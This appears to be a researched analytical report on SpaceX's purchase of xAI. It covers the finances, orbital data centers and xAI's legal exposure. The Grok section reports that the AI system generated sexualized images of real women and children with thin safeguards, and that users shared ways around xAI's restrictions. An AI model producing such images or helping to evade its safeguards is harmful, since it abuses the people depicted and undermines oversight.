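The division spent $40.0 billion on buildings and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, against revenue of $10.9 billion. Starlink could not have covered the difference, since Connectivity's operating profit over the same period was $5.2 billion. The money came mainly from investors. SpaceX received $85.7 billion from its share sale, including the additional shares the banks bought, and it borrowed $25 billion by selling bonds in June.

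SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists $51.3 billion of cash at the end of September, down from $93.5 billion three months earlier. Capital spending across the company was $19.6 billion over the quarter, less than half of the fall. Repaying loans or buying securities could account for much of the rest. In late October, Musk said that SpaceX had raised $40 billion of debt to pay for GPUs, according to 华尔街见闻. At the 5.9% average rate on the June bonds, the interest would be about $2.3 billion a year. The AI division's operating result excludes interest, so it overstates how profitable the business is for shareholders.

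Musk told investors in August that the spending would bring SpaceX's annual revenue to $1 trillion in 2030, a year earlier than he had expected (Fortune, 2026). A more modest defense is that a growing landlord of computing power always spends before it collects rent. Capital spending per dollar of revenue fell from $9.40 to $2.20 in two quarters, which suggests that earlier spending had begun to produce revenue.

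Analysts expect SpaceX's total capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029, according to Gerut. If those forecasts are right, SpaceX will depend on lenders for years, and a fall in rents would reduce its ability to borrow as well as its profits.

#### Chips that Grok could have used

In June SpaceX said it had enough capacity for its tenants and for Grok. Its computing capacity at the end of that month was 1.4 gigawatts, which is the most power the installed equipment can draw, regardless of how much is in use. At the first Colossus's rate of about 1,500 watts per GPU, Anthropic's original 325,000 GPUs would need 0.49 gigawatts and Google's 110,000 would need 0.17. Together they would need 47% of the total, and probably more because newer chips draw more power. Anthropic's payments have since more than doubled.

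Grok therefore had access to roughly half of SpaceX's capacity at midyear, before the enlarged Anthropic deal. That half was about 0.7 gigawatts, more than the division's entire capacity a year earlier. SpaceX also trained a larger base model for Grok 4.7 after the rentals began, so the rentals did not stop development.

The rentals could hold Grok back more in 2027. SpaceX could then reclaim the chips, but it would lose about $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic alone. Grok's revenue from subscriptions and fees would have to grow several times over to replace that income. The more SpaceX borrows against its data centers, the harder it will be to move chips from a paying tenant to Grok, which brings in less.

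## The case for the merger: computing in orbit

Musk's stated reason for buying xAI was that AI would soon have to move into space. In the announcement of 2 February 2026, he described satellites full of AI chips and, as Fortune noticed, did not mention Grok. SpaceX has since named the planned network Starmind and obtained a license for it, but has not launched any of the satellites, and every computer it rents to Anthropic and Google is on the ground.

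### Musk's argument

Parts of the announcement read more like science fiction than a business plan. Musk wrote of making a "sentient sun" and of data centers in space paying for bases on the Moon. The argument for the merger itself needs five premises:

1. AI will need more electricity than the ground can supply.
2. Sunlight in orbit is plentiful and nearly constant.
3. Starship will make it cheap enough to launch computers.
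4. Chips can stay cool and keep working in space.
5. One company must own both the rockets and the AI business.

Musk wrote that AI's demand for electricity "simply cannot be met with terrestrial solutions", according to SpaceDaily. He seems to have assumed that rockets and AI belonged in one company. Forrester (2026), in *Musk merges SpaceX with xAI*, quotes him calling the result a "vertically-integrated innovation engine", but that description does not explain why a contract between the two companies would not have been enough.

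According to Telecompetitor's summary, Musk estimated that a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, would add 100 gigawatts of capacity annually, and he saw a path to ten times that. That 100 gigawatts is about 70 times SpaceX's entire capacity on the ground in June 2026. He also estimated that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years, or between February 2028 and February 2029.

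### Electricity on the ground

Forecasters agree that data centers will need much more power. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that their worldwide consumption would rise from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030. Agentic Phenomenology's *Orbital Computation* (2026) cites a forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte that power demand from AI data centers in the United States will grow from 4 gigawatts in 2024 to 123 gigawatts in 2035, about a quarter of the average power the country uses today.

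These increases are large, but power generation on Earth may still be able to meet them. The agency's forecast works out to about 10 gigawatts of additional continuous supply a year worldwide. China alone installed about 277 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, which produce around 40 gigawatts averaged over day and night. The forecast may be too low, because AI companies have raised their spending sharply since it was made, but demand would have to exceed it by a wide margin to outstrip what can be built on Earth.

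Musk's claim is easier to defend if it is about delays in getting power. A company that wants a gigawatt in Virginia next year cannot use a solar farm in Qinghai. It has to wait for a grid connection or buy generators, and it may face local opposition, which Tangermann (2026), in *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space*, describes as widespread among Americans. Satellites would avoid both the grid and local opposition. But they would relieve a shortage in the next few years only if SpaceX could launch them faster than other companies can build power plants. SpaceX itself added a gigawatt on the ground in the year to June 2026.

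### Sunlight in orbit

The claim about sunlight is mostly right. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square meter facing it, with no clouds and, in some orbits, almost no night. In November 2025, Google researchers published a design for orbital computing, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. Google estimated that a solar panel in orbit could collect up to eight times as much energy per year as the same panel on the ground.

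The best orbits for this are sun-synchronous orbits that follow the line between day and night, keeping the same angle to the Sun all year. A satellite there crosses the equator at about six in the morning and six in the evening, local time, and stays in sunlight nearly all year. But SpaceX's license also covers orbits tilted 30 degrees from the equator, according to MadRobot's *SpaceX wins US approval to launch 1 million AI data centre satellites* (2026). Satellites there spend up to about 35 minutes of each 95-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow, so they need heavy batteries or must stop working during that time. Musk's statement that "It's always sunny in space" is therefore true for only part of the planned network.

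Free electricity would also reduce costs only modestly, because the chips cost much more than the power they use. If the $30,000 chip that loses $6,000 of value a year draws 1,500 watts, as at the first Colossus, its electricity costs about $530 a year at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $1,050 at 8 cents. Free power would therefore cut the combined annual cost of depreciation and electricity by only 8% to 15%, before counting the cost of launching the satellite.

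SpaceX could reply that getting electricity at all matters more than its price. A chip earns nothing without power, and Anthropic pays thousands of dollars a month for a working one. This is a reasonable case for orbital computing during a shortage, when tenants will pay extra. Musk made a different case, that space would be the cheapest place to compute.

### The cost of launch

In 2025 SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 launch for about $70 million. The rocket can lift roughly 17.5 tons when SpaceX recovers the first stage, so a customer with a full load paid about $4,000 per kilogram. Starship is supposed to cost far less because SpaceX intends to reuse all of it.

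The launch cost that matters for computing is the cost per kilowatt, which also depends on the satellite's weight. SpaceX's target of 100 kilowatts per ton works out to 10 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt, compared with 40 kilograms at 25 kilowatts per ton.

| Launch price per kilogram | Launch cost per kilowatt at 100 kW per ton | Launch cost per kilowatt at 25 kW per ton |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
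| $500 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| $200 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| $30 | $300 | $1,200 |

On the ground, a kilowatt of continuous power for five years costs about $1,750 at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. To match that, SpaceX would need to meet its target weight and launch for about $175 per kilogram. Google's researchers put the threshold at a similar $200 and thought launch prices might fall that far by the mid-2030s, well after Musk's date. Starcloud, a start-up that also plans orbital data centers, has used a figure of $30, although its chief executive cited $500 in March, according to Canales (2026) in *Starmind*.

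The weight target is ambitious too. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a 72-GPU rack for data centers on the ground, weighs nearly 1.4 tons and draws about 120 kilowatts. That is less than 90 kilowatts per ton, not counting solar panels, radiators, batteries or a hull. SpaceX would have to make the computer much lighter to fit these other parts within the target.

This calculation leaves out several costs on both sides. A ground data center needs buildings, cooling equipment and a grid connection, and a satellite needs panels and radiators that can survive in space. Canales reviewed four independent cost models that try to include these costs. In the model most favorable to orbit, computing there costs about 50% more than on the ground, and in the least favorable it costs over three times as much. Canales used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's license, but SpaceX itself has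 warned investors that its orbital plans are unproven and might never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report relayed by Via Satellite (2026).

#### How many launches

SpaceX concedes in its S-1 that 100 gigawatts a year "will require thousands of launches per year". It is designing Starship to carry 100 tons per flight, so launching a million tons in a year would take 10,000 flights, or more than one an hour. Starship has reached orbit twice. By Canales's count, US authorities have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites.

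If each of those 145 flights carried 100 tons of satellites at the target weight, they would add about 1.45 gigawatts a year, slightly more than all the capacity SpaceX had on the ground in June. SpaceX would have to give up every other use of the rocket, including new Starlink satellites and flights to the Moon. Even so, computing in orbit could be a worthwhile business while falling far short of Musk's goal.

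The best argument for SpaceX is that it quickly made reuse of the Falcon 9 routine. It also launches its own payloads at cost, while its customers pay a price that includes a profit. We can't infer the cost of a Starship flight from either fact, because that cost depends on how often the rocket flies and how much repair it needs between flights.

### Cooling

On the ground, air or water carries heat away from a computer's chips. A satellite in orbit is surrounded by vacuum, so it can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. SpaceX told regulators in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that it would rely on this "radiative cooling".

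The heat that a flat radiator sheds from both sides is:

P = 2 × ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the power in watts and A is the area of one side in square meters. T is the temperature in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. The emissivity, ε, compares the surface with a perfect radiator, which has a value of 1, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. For a radiator at 330 K (57°C) with an emissivity of 0.9, each square meter sheds:

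2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 330⁴ ≈ 1,210 watts

A megawatt of computing therefore needs about 830 square meters of radiator, a little over three tennis courts. Because the temperature appears to the fourth power, a slightly hotter radiator can be much smaller:

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square meter | Area for 1 megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 0.83 kW | 1,210 m² |
| 330 K (57°C) | 1.21 kW | 830 m² |
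| 360 K (87°C) | 1.71 kW | 580 m² |
| 400 K (127°C) | 2.61 kW | 380 m² |

The chips limit how hot SpaceX can run the radiator. Heat flows from hot to cold, so the chips have to be hotter than the radiator, and today's processors slow down or fail somewhere around 100°C. A heat pump could make the radiator hotter than the chips, but it would add weight and use power, which becomes more heat.

These areas also don't account for incoming heat. If the Sun shone directly on one side of the 330 K radiator and the surface absorbed a fifth of the light, each square meter would take in about 270 watts, and the area needed to shed a megawatt would rise to about 1,070 square meters. Engineers can avoid most of this by turning the radiator edge-on to the Sun. Infrared heat from the Earth is harder to avoid in a low orbit.

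Cooling is still possible. The same megawatt needs about 2,900 square meters of solar panels at 25% efficiency, so the radiators would be much smaller than the panels. Weight is the bigger difficulty. If the radiator, with its pipes and coolant, weighs 5 kilograms per square meter, it would take up about 4.1 tons for each megawatt at 330 K, or 2.9 tons at 360 K, of the 10 tons that SpaceX's target allows for the entire satellite. A large radiator is also more likely to be hit by tiny meteoroids, and a puncture could drain the coolant.

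### Radiation, repairs and data links

Earth's magnetic field and atmosphere protect computers on the ground from most radiation. In orbit, fast particles can flip a bit in a chip's memory, which may corrupt a calculation. Years of exposure also damage the chip.

Early evidence on whether AI chips can withstand radiation in orbit is encouraging. Google's researchers put one of the company's AI chips in a proton beam. The chip's memory was the most sensitive part, and it began to show irregularities only after nearly three times the dose they expected a shielded chip to receive in five years. Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 in November 2025, then used it to train a small language model and run one of Google's. This showed that a chip made for ground data centers can do useful work in orbit, but a single chip is weak evidence about failure rates in a network of millions.

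Repairs are a harder problem. Meta reported that when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, faults in the GPUs and their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. Not every interruption meant a dead chip, but technicians on the ground can replace the chips that die. In orbit, SpaceX would have to carry spares or accept the loss. The $30,000 chip in the earlier example is worth $15,000 on average over its life. If SpaceX lost an extra 3.5% of its chips each year because nobody could repair them, the loss would average about $525 per chip per year, which would cancel the saving from not buying electricity at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

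SpaceX could answer that chips become obsolete in about five years anyway, so it would replace whole satellites instead of repairing them. This makes sense if launches are very cheap. Musk's promise of "little operating or maintenance costs" would then depend on the cost of replacing satellites.

Which work moves to orbit first will probably depend on the data links. Starmind satellites would communicate mainly by laser, with each other and with Starlink satellites, which would pass the data to the ground. That should be enough for inference, because questions and answers contain little data and one satellite with 72 GPUs could hold a large model on its own. Training a frontier model would be much harder, since chips on many satellites would have to stay synchronized. Google's design therefore keeps satellites within a few hundred meters of one another. Its researchers sent 1.6 terabits per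 second over one pair of optical transceivers in the laboratory, but they have not yet shown that a formation of satellites could do the same.

### The Starmind license

Satellite operators in the United States need permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages the use of radio frequencies. On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied for up to a million satellites. In its notice asking for public comment, the FCC (2026) repeated SpaceX's description of the network as a first step toward a civilization that "can harness the Sun’s full power".

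The FCC's Space Bureau approved most of the application on 25 November. It found that the license would serve the public interest by letting SpaceX "pioneer emergent technology" (order quoted in David, 2026, *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation*). A million satellites would be about 100 times the number of working Starlinks. The bureau allowed orbits between 500 and 1,002 kilometers up, in six altitude bands, although SpaceX had asked to go as high as 2,000.

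Strictly speaking, the FCC licensed a backup radio. SpaceX may use certain frequencies in emergencies and when the lasers are not enough, but it must stop if it interferes with another operator, and it has no protection if somebody interferes with Starmind. The FCC did not judge whether data centers in orbit make commercial sense and, according to Canales, said that this was not its decision.

The order sets deadlines, which Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, lists:

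| Deadline | Satellites SpaceX must have deployed |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 |

SpaceX could meet the license's deadlines for the first seven years with one satellite, but it would then need 100,000 within two more years. The FCC often requires an operator to post a bond that it forfeits if it fails to build its network, but new rules exempted SpaceX. The license therefore costs SpaceX little to hold, so it is weak evidence that the company will build the network.

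#### Debris

The most important restriction is that the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only below 600 kilometers, where traces of atmosphere usually drag a dead satellite down within a few years or decades. At 1,000 kilometers, a dead satellite can stay up for centuries and endanger anything that crosses its path. The FCC postponed a decision on SpaceX's request to leave some dead satellites in much higher orbits or in orbit around the Sun.

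Four of the six altitude bands still need an approved disposal plan, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), and Canales finds that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites in those four bands. The FCC has authorized a network of up to a million satellites in principle, but SpaceX can therefore start on only a small part of it without further approval. Even that part worries other operators, since the first satellites would fly just below Canadian ones (Boucher, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*, 2026).

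If each satellite lasted five years, about 550 from a network of a million would burn up in the atmosphere every day. The Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on the sustainable use of space, asked the FCC to examine the effects of so many reentries and launches. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the FCC's approval of the network because the satellites would spoil observations. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives their size as 70 to 75 meters, so they could be conspicuous in the night sky.

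The FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. Two months earlier, it had exempted space activities from certain federal environmental rules (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*). The FCC did not study these effects, so the license does not show that the network would be harmless.

### Nvidia's hardware and the first launch

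On 1 December, six days after the FCC's decision, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer for the satellites. It holds 72 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, according to *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* (Udinmwen, 2026). Nvidia says the computer has the same computing power as the version for ground data centers in a third of the space. Liquid carries heat from the chips to radiators that unfold after launch.

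At 1,500 watts per GPU, the computer would need about 108 kilowatts, and probably more because newer chips draw more power. It would need about 320 square meters of solar panels and, by the formula for cooling, a radiator of about 90 square meters at 330 K. Both could fit on a satellite 70 meters long. Each Starmind satellite would have to shed more heat than the main cooling system of the International Space Station, which NASA designed to shed 70 kilowatts.

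The full network of a million such satellites would have a capacity of about 108 gigawatts, roughly what Musk talked about launching every year. SpaceX has until 2040 to finish the network. It could put more computing into later satellites, and it plans several versions of the hardware, according to the FCC notice.

The announcement is good evidence that a serious supplier is working on the problem, but weaker evidence that the solution works, since Nvidia can sell chips even if running them in orbit is unprofitable. Tangermann also suspects Nvidia of trying to reassure investors after its shares had fallen about 30% in six months.

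SpaceX's S-1 gave 2028 as the date for the first launches, but on its August earnings call the company moved it up to 2027. Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* puts the launch of the first satellite, Starmind AI1, in late 2027. If SpaceX meets that date, it will have between a few months and a little over a year to make orbit the cheapest place to compute within the time Musk predicted. Launching one satellite in 2027 looks achievable if a rocket is ready, but making orbit cheaper than the ground by early 2029 does not. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most.

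### Whether SpaceX needed to own xAI

Even if SpaceX solves all of these problems and computing in orbit becomes profitable, its shareholders will have gained from the purchase of xAI only to the extent that SpaceX could not have built that business without xAI.

SpaceX had already begun pursuing computing in orbit when it announced the merger. It had applied for the satellite license three days earlier, according to Milbank's *February 2026 Space Business Review* (2026). Musk had presumably decided on the merger by then, so the date does not show that SpaceX would have gone ahead alone. But SpaceX owned the rockets, the satellite factories and Starlink's laser network, and the chips come from Nvidia rather than xAI.

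Nvidia and SpaceX designed Kyber Galaxy together, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Partners With SpaceX On 'Kyber Galaxy' Orbital AI System* (2026), and neither had to buy the other. The design work arguably required the closest technical cooperation of any part of the project, because the computer has to fit the satellite's power supply and cooling.

Other companies are trying to compute in orbit without a merger. The Secure World Foundation lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centers, five of them American. Starcloud put its H100 in orbit on a SpaceX rocket three months before SpaceX bought xAI. In May 2026, Starcloud also arranged to use Starlink's laser links, according to Carroll, the editor of the trade publication Converge! Network Digest. Google, which has AI models and chips but no rockets, planned in 2025 to fly two test satellites with the satellite company Planet by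 early 2027. Sophia Space, a smaller start-up, raised $10 million in February 2026.

These companies have not shown that contracts work at scale. Starcloud's satellite was tiny, and $10 million would not buy a single Falcon 9 launch. They also depend on SpaceX, which is about to compete with them, though it already sells launches to other competitors. Amazon opposed the Starmind license and has booked Falcon 9 flights for its Leo satellites, which compete with Starlink.

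#### What a merger could add

Economists have a general argument for mergers of this kind, based on what they call the hold-up problem. If SpaceX spent $10 billion on satellites built for one AI company, that customer could demand a lower price once they were in orbit, because SpaceX could not bring them down and use them for something else. Foreseeing this, SpaceX might never build them. A merger removes this risk by making the supplier and the customer one company.

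The argument applies only weakly here. Kyber Galaxy uses GPUs that any AI company could rent, so SpaceX could look for another tenant, as it does on the ground. Musk also controlled both SpaceX and xAI before the merger, so neither could hold up the other without his consent. But because he controlled both, every contract between them would have raised the question of which company he was favoring. The merger replaced a series of such disputes with one over the exchange of shares.

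A better argument is that an untested network needs a first customer who will tolerate failures. Anthropic might not want to run Claude on satellites that could fail, while Musk can decide to run Grok on them. SpaceX did something similar with Starlink, whose satellites gave the Falcon 9 regular launches. But SpaceX did not have to own the websites that Starlink's customers visit, and xAI could have agreed by contract to rent the first Starmind satellites. xAI's engineers had also built Colossus quickly, and their experience should help, though SpaceX could have hired them as contractors.

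*xAI Blasts Off*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists more funding for AI research among the effects of the merger. This clearly benefited xAI, which had expensive debts. SpaceX did not need such help to put computers in orbit, and since the merger it has spent its AI money mainly on data centers on the ground.

SpaceX's real advantage in orbital computing is that it can launch its own satellites at cost, which it could already do before it bought xAI. Without the merger, SpaceX's earlier shareholders could have owned all of Starmind. They now own about 80% of what they had, plus the same share of xAI, so Starmind's success would not by itself make the merger a good deal for them.

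## The legal and safety obligations that came with xAI

SpaceX's shareholders became exposed to xAI's legal problems when SpaceX bought the company in February 2026. At the time, regulators in Europe and the United States were investigating sexualized images that Grok had made of real women and children, and people living near xAI's data centers were objecting to the gas turbines that powered them. xAI had also published promises about the safety of its models, and new laws had made some of those promises legal obligations.

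### Liability after an acquisition

A company that harms someone or breaks a contract remains responsible after its shares change hands. Suppose Harbour Bread Ltd, the bakery company in the earlier example, sold bread that made customers ill, and a month later Miller Foods sold the company to the supermarket chain. The customers can still sue Harbour Bread, whatever name the bakery now uses. If a court awards them £4 million and Harbour Bread has only £3 million, they can take all of it. The supermarket loses the value of its shares in Harbour Bread, but it does not normally have to pay the missing £1 million.

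*The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Star, says SpaceX bought xAI through a triangular merger. In a triangular merger, the buyer sets up a temporary company to merge with the target. The merged business becomes the buyer's subsidiary and keeps the target's debts, contracts and lawsuits. The Star's conclusion that this protects SpaceX from any legal liability from xAI is too strong. In NDTV's article of the same title, the corporate lawyer Gary Simon says only that a target's earlier liabilities do not "necessarily" become the parent's.

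A parent company can agree to take on liability, as SpaceX did when it guaranteed the leases with Valor. It can also be liable for its own conduct. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent would be liable for toxic waste if it ran the polluting plant itself, but not merely because it owned the subsidiary that did. More rarely, a court ignores the separation between the two companies because the parent has used the subsidiary to commit fraud or has treated the subsidiary's money as its own.

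The change of name to SpaceXAI did not transfer any liability to SpaceX, but integrating the two companies could. A claimant would have a stronger case against SpaceX if they could show that SpaceX's own managers ran a power plant or decided how to release a model, rather than only that SpaceX owns the shares.

### The Grok image affair

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could alter photos of real people by giving Grok a short instruction. Many asked it to undress people or put them in sexual poses. The targets included celebrities, politicians and reportedly children, and the photos were often ordinary ones that people had posted online, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*.

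Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, says that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this number by examining a sample of 20,000 images and scaling up the result. That method doesn't justify "at least", but even a much lower number would be grave.

Vergnolle blames weak safeguards. She cites internal documents, reported by The Washington Post, which indicate that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

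X first responded by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Users were responsible for what they asked for, but the warning left out the company's part in supplying the tool. Later in January, X said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing.

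The problem persisted in June. According to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, and people were openly sharing instructions for getting around xAI's restrictions. X's January promise was so narrow that these findings do not show X broke it, because Grok.com is separate from the Grok account on X.

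#### Regulators and claimants

| Who acted | Against whom | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | X | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks from Grok | Still open in December 2026 |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | X's Irish company | Use of personal data in the images | Opened in February 2026 |
| Ofcom, the UK media regulator | X | Illegal images on X | Opened in January 2026 |
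| UK Information Commissioner's Office | X's Irish company and X.AI LLC | Use of personal data in the images | Opened in February 2026 |
| California's attorney general | xAI | Making and spreading the images | Opened in January 2026 |
| Private claimants in the United States | xAI | Harm from the images and missing safeguards | Lawsuits, including one reported in September 2026 |

It is less clear how far the British and Californian inquiries have progressed. None of the regulators in the table initially named SpaceX, which did not own xAI or X when the affair began.

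The European case depends partly on whether X's obligations cover Grok. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess the risks that arise from their services and "related systems". X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, even if X objects that another company makes it. Her argument is weaker for Grok.com but persuasive for the Grok account on X, where users made requests and saw the results without leaving the platform.

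In July the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the same act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X probably submitted the plan in response to a December 2025 decision that fined it €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The approval did not end the Grok investigation. Ireland's media regulator has since opened another case, on whether X checks users' ages effectively (Coimisiún na Meán's *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (2026)). An EU ban on AI tools for "nudification" took effect in early December, too late to cover the original images.

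In the UK, Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also hold a parent company jointly liable, and the limit then depends on the whole group's revenue. On 2025 figures, 10% of revenue would be $320 million for the AI segment and $1.87 billion for SpaceX. The merger may therefore have raised the maximum fine for X's conduct, although Ofcom would first have to add SpaceX to the case. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating the images, because the law does not cover every kind of chatbot.

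American claimants have mostly targeted the developer. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January over images of her, and xAI responded by filing its own suit in Texas, where its terms of service require disputes to be brought. Vergnolle cites claimants who accuse xAI of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails" and of training Grok on child sexual abuse material. The second allegation is much more serious than a failure to block users' requests.

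### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI built its data centers faster than the local utilities could supply them with power, and it filled the gap with gas turbines. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organization NAACP, said that xAI had installed as many as 35 turbines at the first Colossus without air permits. The county health department issued a permit for 15 of them that July.

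The main dispute is now in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP accuses X.AI Corp. of unlawfully installing and running dozens of turbines for Colossus II, according to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which contribute to smog, and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

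The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue polluters when the government does not. The US Justice Department tried to end the NAACP's suit against xAI, but the court refused in October, as Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) and *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) report.

On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's own attempt to have the case dismissed. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her reasons. She found that the plaintiffs had the right to sue under the act, and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. Mobile status could have exempted them from the permit rules for fixed plants. She also rejected two constitutional arguments, including the claim that lawsuits by private citizens take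 over the president's job of enforcing the law.

The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether xAI broke the law. xAI has also tried to pause the case by telling a federal appeals court that the US military relies on Grok for targeting. If true, that is a reason for a judge to be careful about shutting off the power, but it does not affect whether the turbines needed permits.

News reports gave different names for the company that failed to get the NAACP's turbine lawsuit dismissed. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) named xAI, while *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) named SpaceX. A judgment against X.AI Corp. would not automatically let the NAACP collect from SpaceX, though the difference is harmless in a headline.

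Another group of Mississippi residents has sued both xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in a proposed class action, a single case on behalf of many people. They allege that noise from the power plant has lowered the value of their homes, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. To win against SpaceX, they will probably have to show that it helped run the plant or give a court some other reason to hold it liable for its subsidiary.

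### The suit to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). In *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), Public Citizen also accuses the companies of spreading the means to make biological weapons.

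Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs named SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. This is the best sign yet that the October name change extended to the legal entities. One is an LLC and the other a Corp., like X.AI LLC and X.AI Corp., so SpaceX has probably renamed those two companies, though it could have set up new ones. Neither a new legal name nor a new brand would cancel debts or lawsuits.

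The plaintiffs sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. They list five practices they consider unlawful, including building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. They want a court order, not damages. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

The plaintiffs face two large obstacles. They must show that they have lost money or property, although California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff to fight the practice it is challenging. They must also persuade a judge that California law forbids what the companies are doing. The executives' warnings help show that the companies knew of the danger, but taking a known risk is not always illegal. The defendants can also point out that the state already has a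 frontier AI law, which requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents but does not require them to stop.

An order to stop would prevent SpaceX's AI division from developing a successor to Grok 4.7. It would also bind Anthropic and Google, which rent SpaceX's chips. Both would still need computers to run their existing models, but they would need fewer for training and could end their rentals after their notice periods. SpaceX therefore has a financial interest in its rivals' defense as well as its own.

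### What SpaceX discloses about these risks

In its S-1, SpaceX warned investors about Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which produce raunchy images or voice responses with fewer safety filters. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the company feared regulatory scrutiny and damage to its reputation. SpaceX also warned that the investigations into abusive images could cause it to lose access to some markets, according to a summary in AllMind's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt*.

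SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses at the end of 2025. Only part of this money relates to Grok's images, although Clubic described the full amount (about €460 million by its conversion) as the legal risk from Grok. In August, SpaceX reported $354 million for losses that were "probable and reasonably estimable" (MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026)). According to Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026), the disputes behind the filing include privacy claims in California, patent cases in Texas and disputes over content moderation on both sides of the Atlantic.

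The $176 million fall in the reserve does not show that the danger is shrinking. SpaceX may have paid settlements, which would reduce the reserve. Accounting rules also exclude losses that are merely possible or that nobody can estimate, however large. Fines from unfinished investigations are often excluded for these reasons, and the November suit could ruin the division even if the reserve includes nothing for it.

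The reserve is also small relative to the business, equal to about 5% of the AI division's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX faces a larger risk from orders that restrict what it may do, such as a ban on running turbines or on offering Grok in a country, and reserves do not measure that risk.

### Safety frameworks and legal duties

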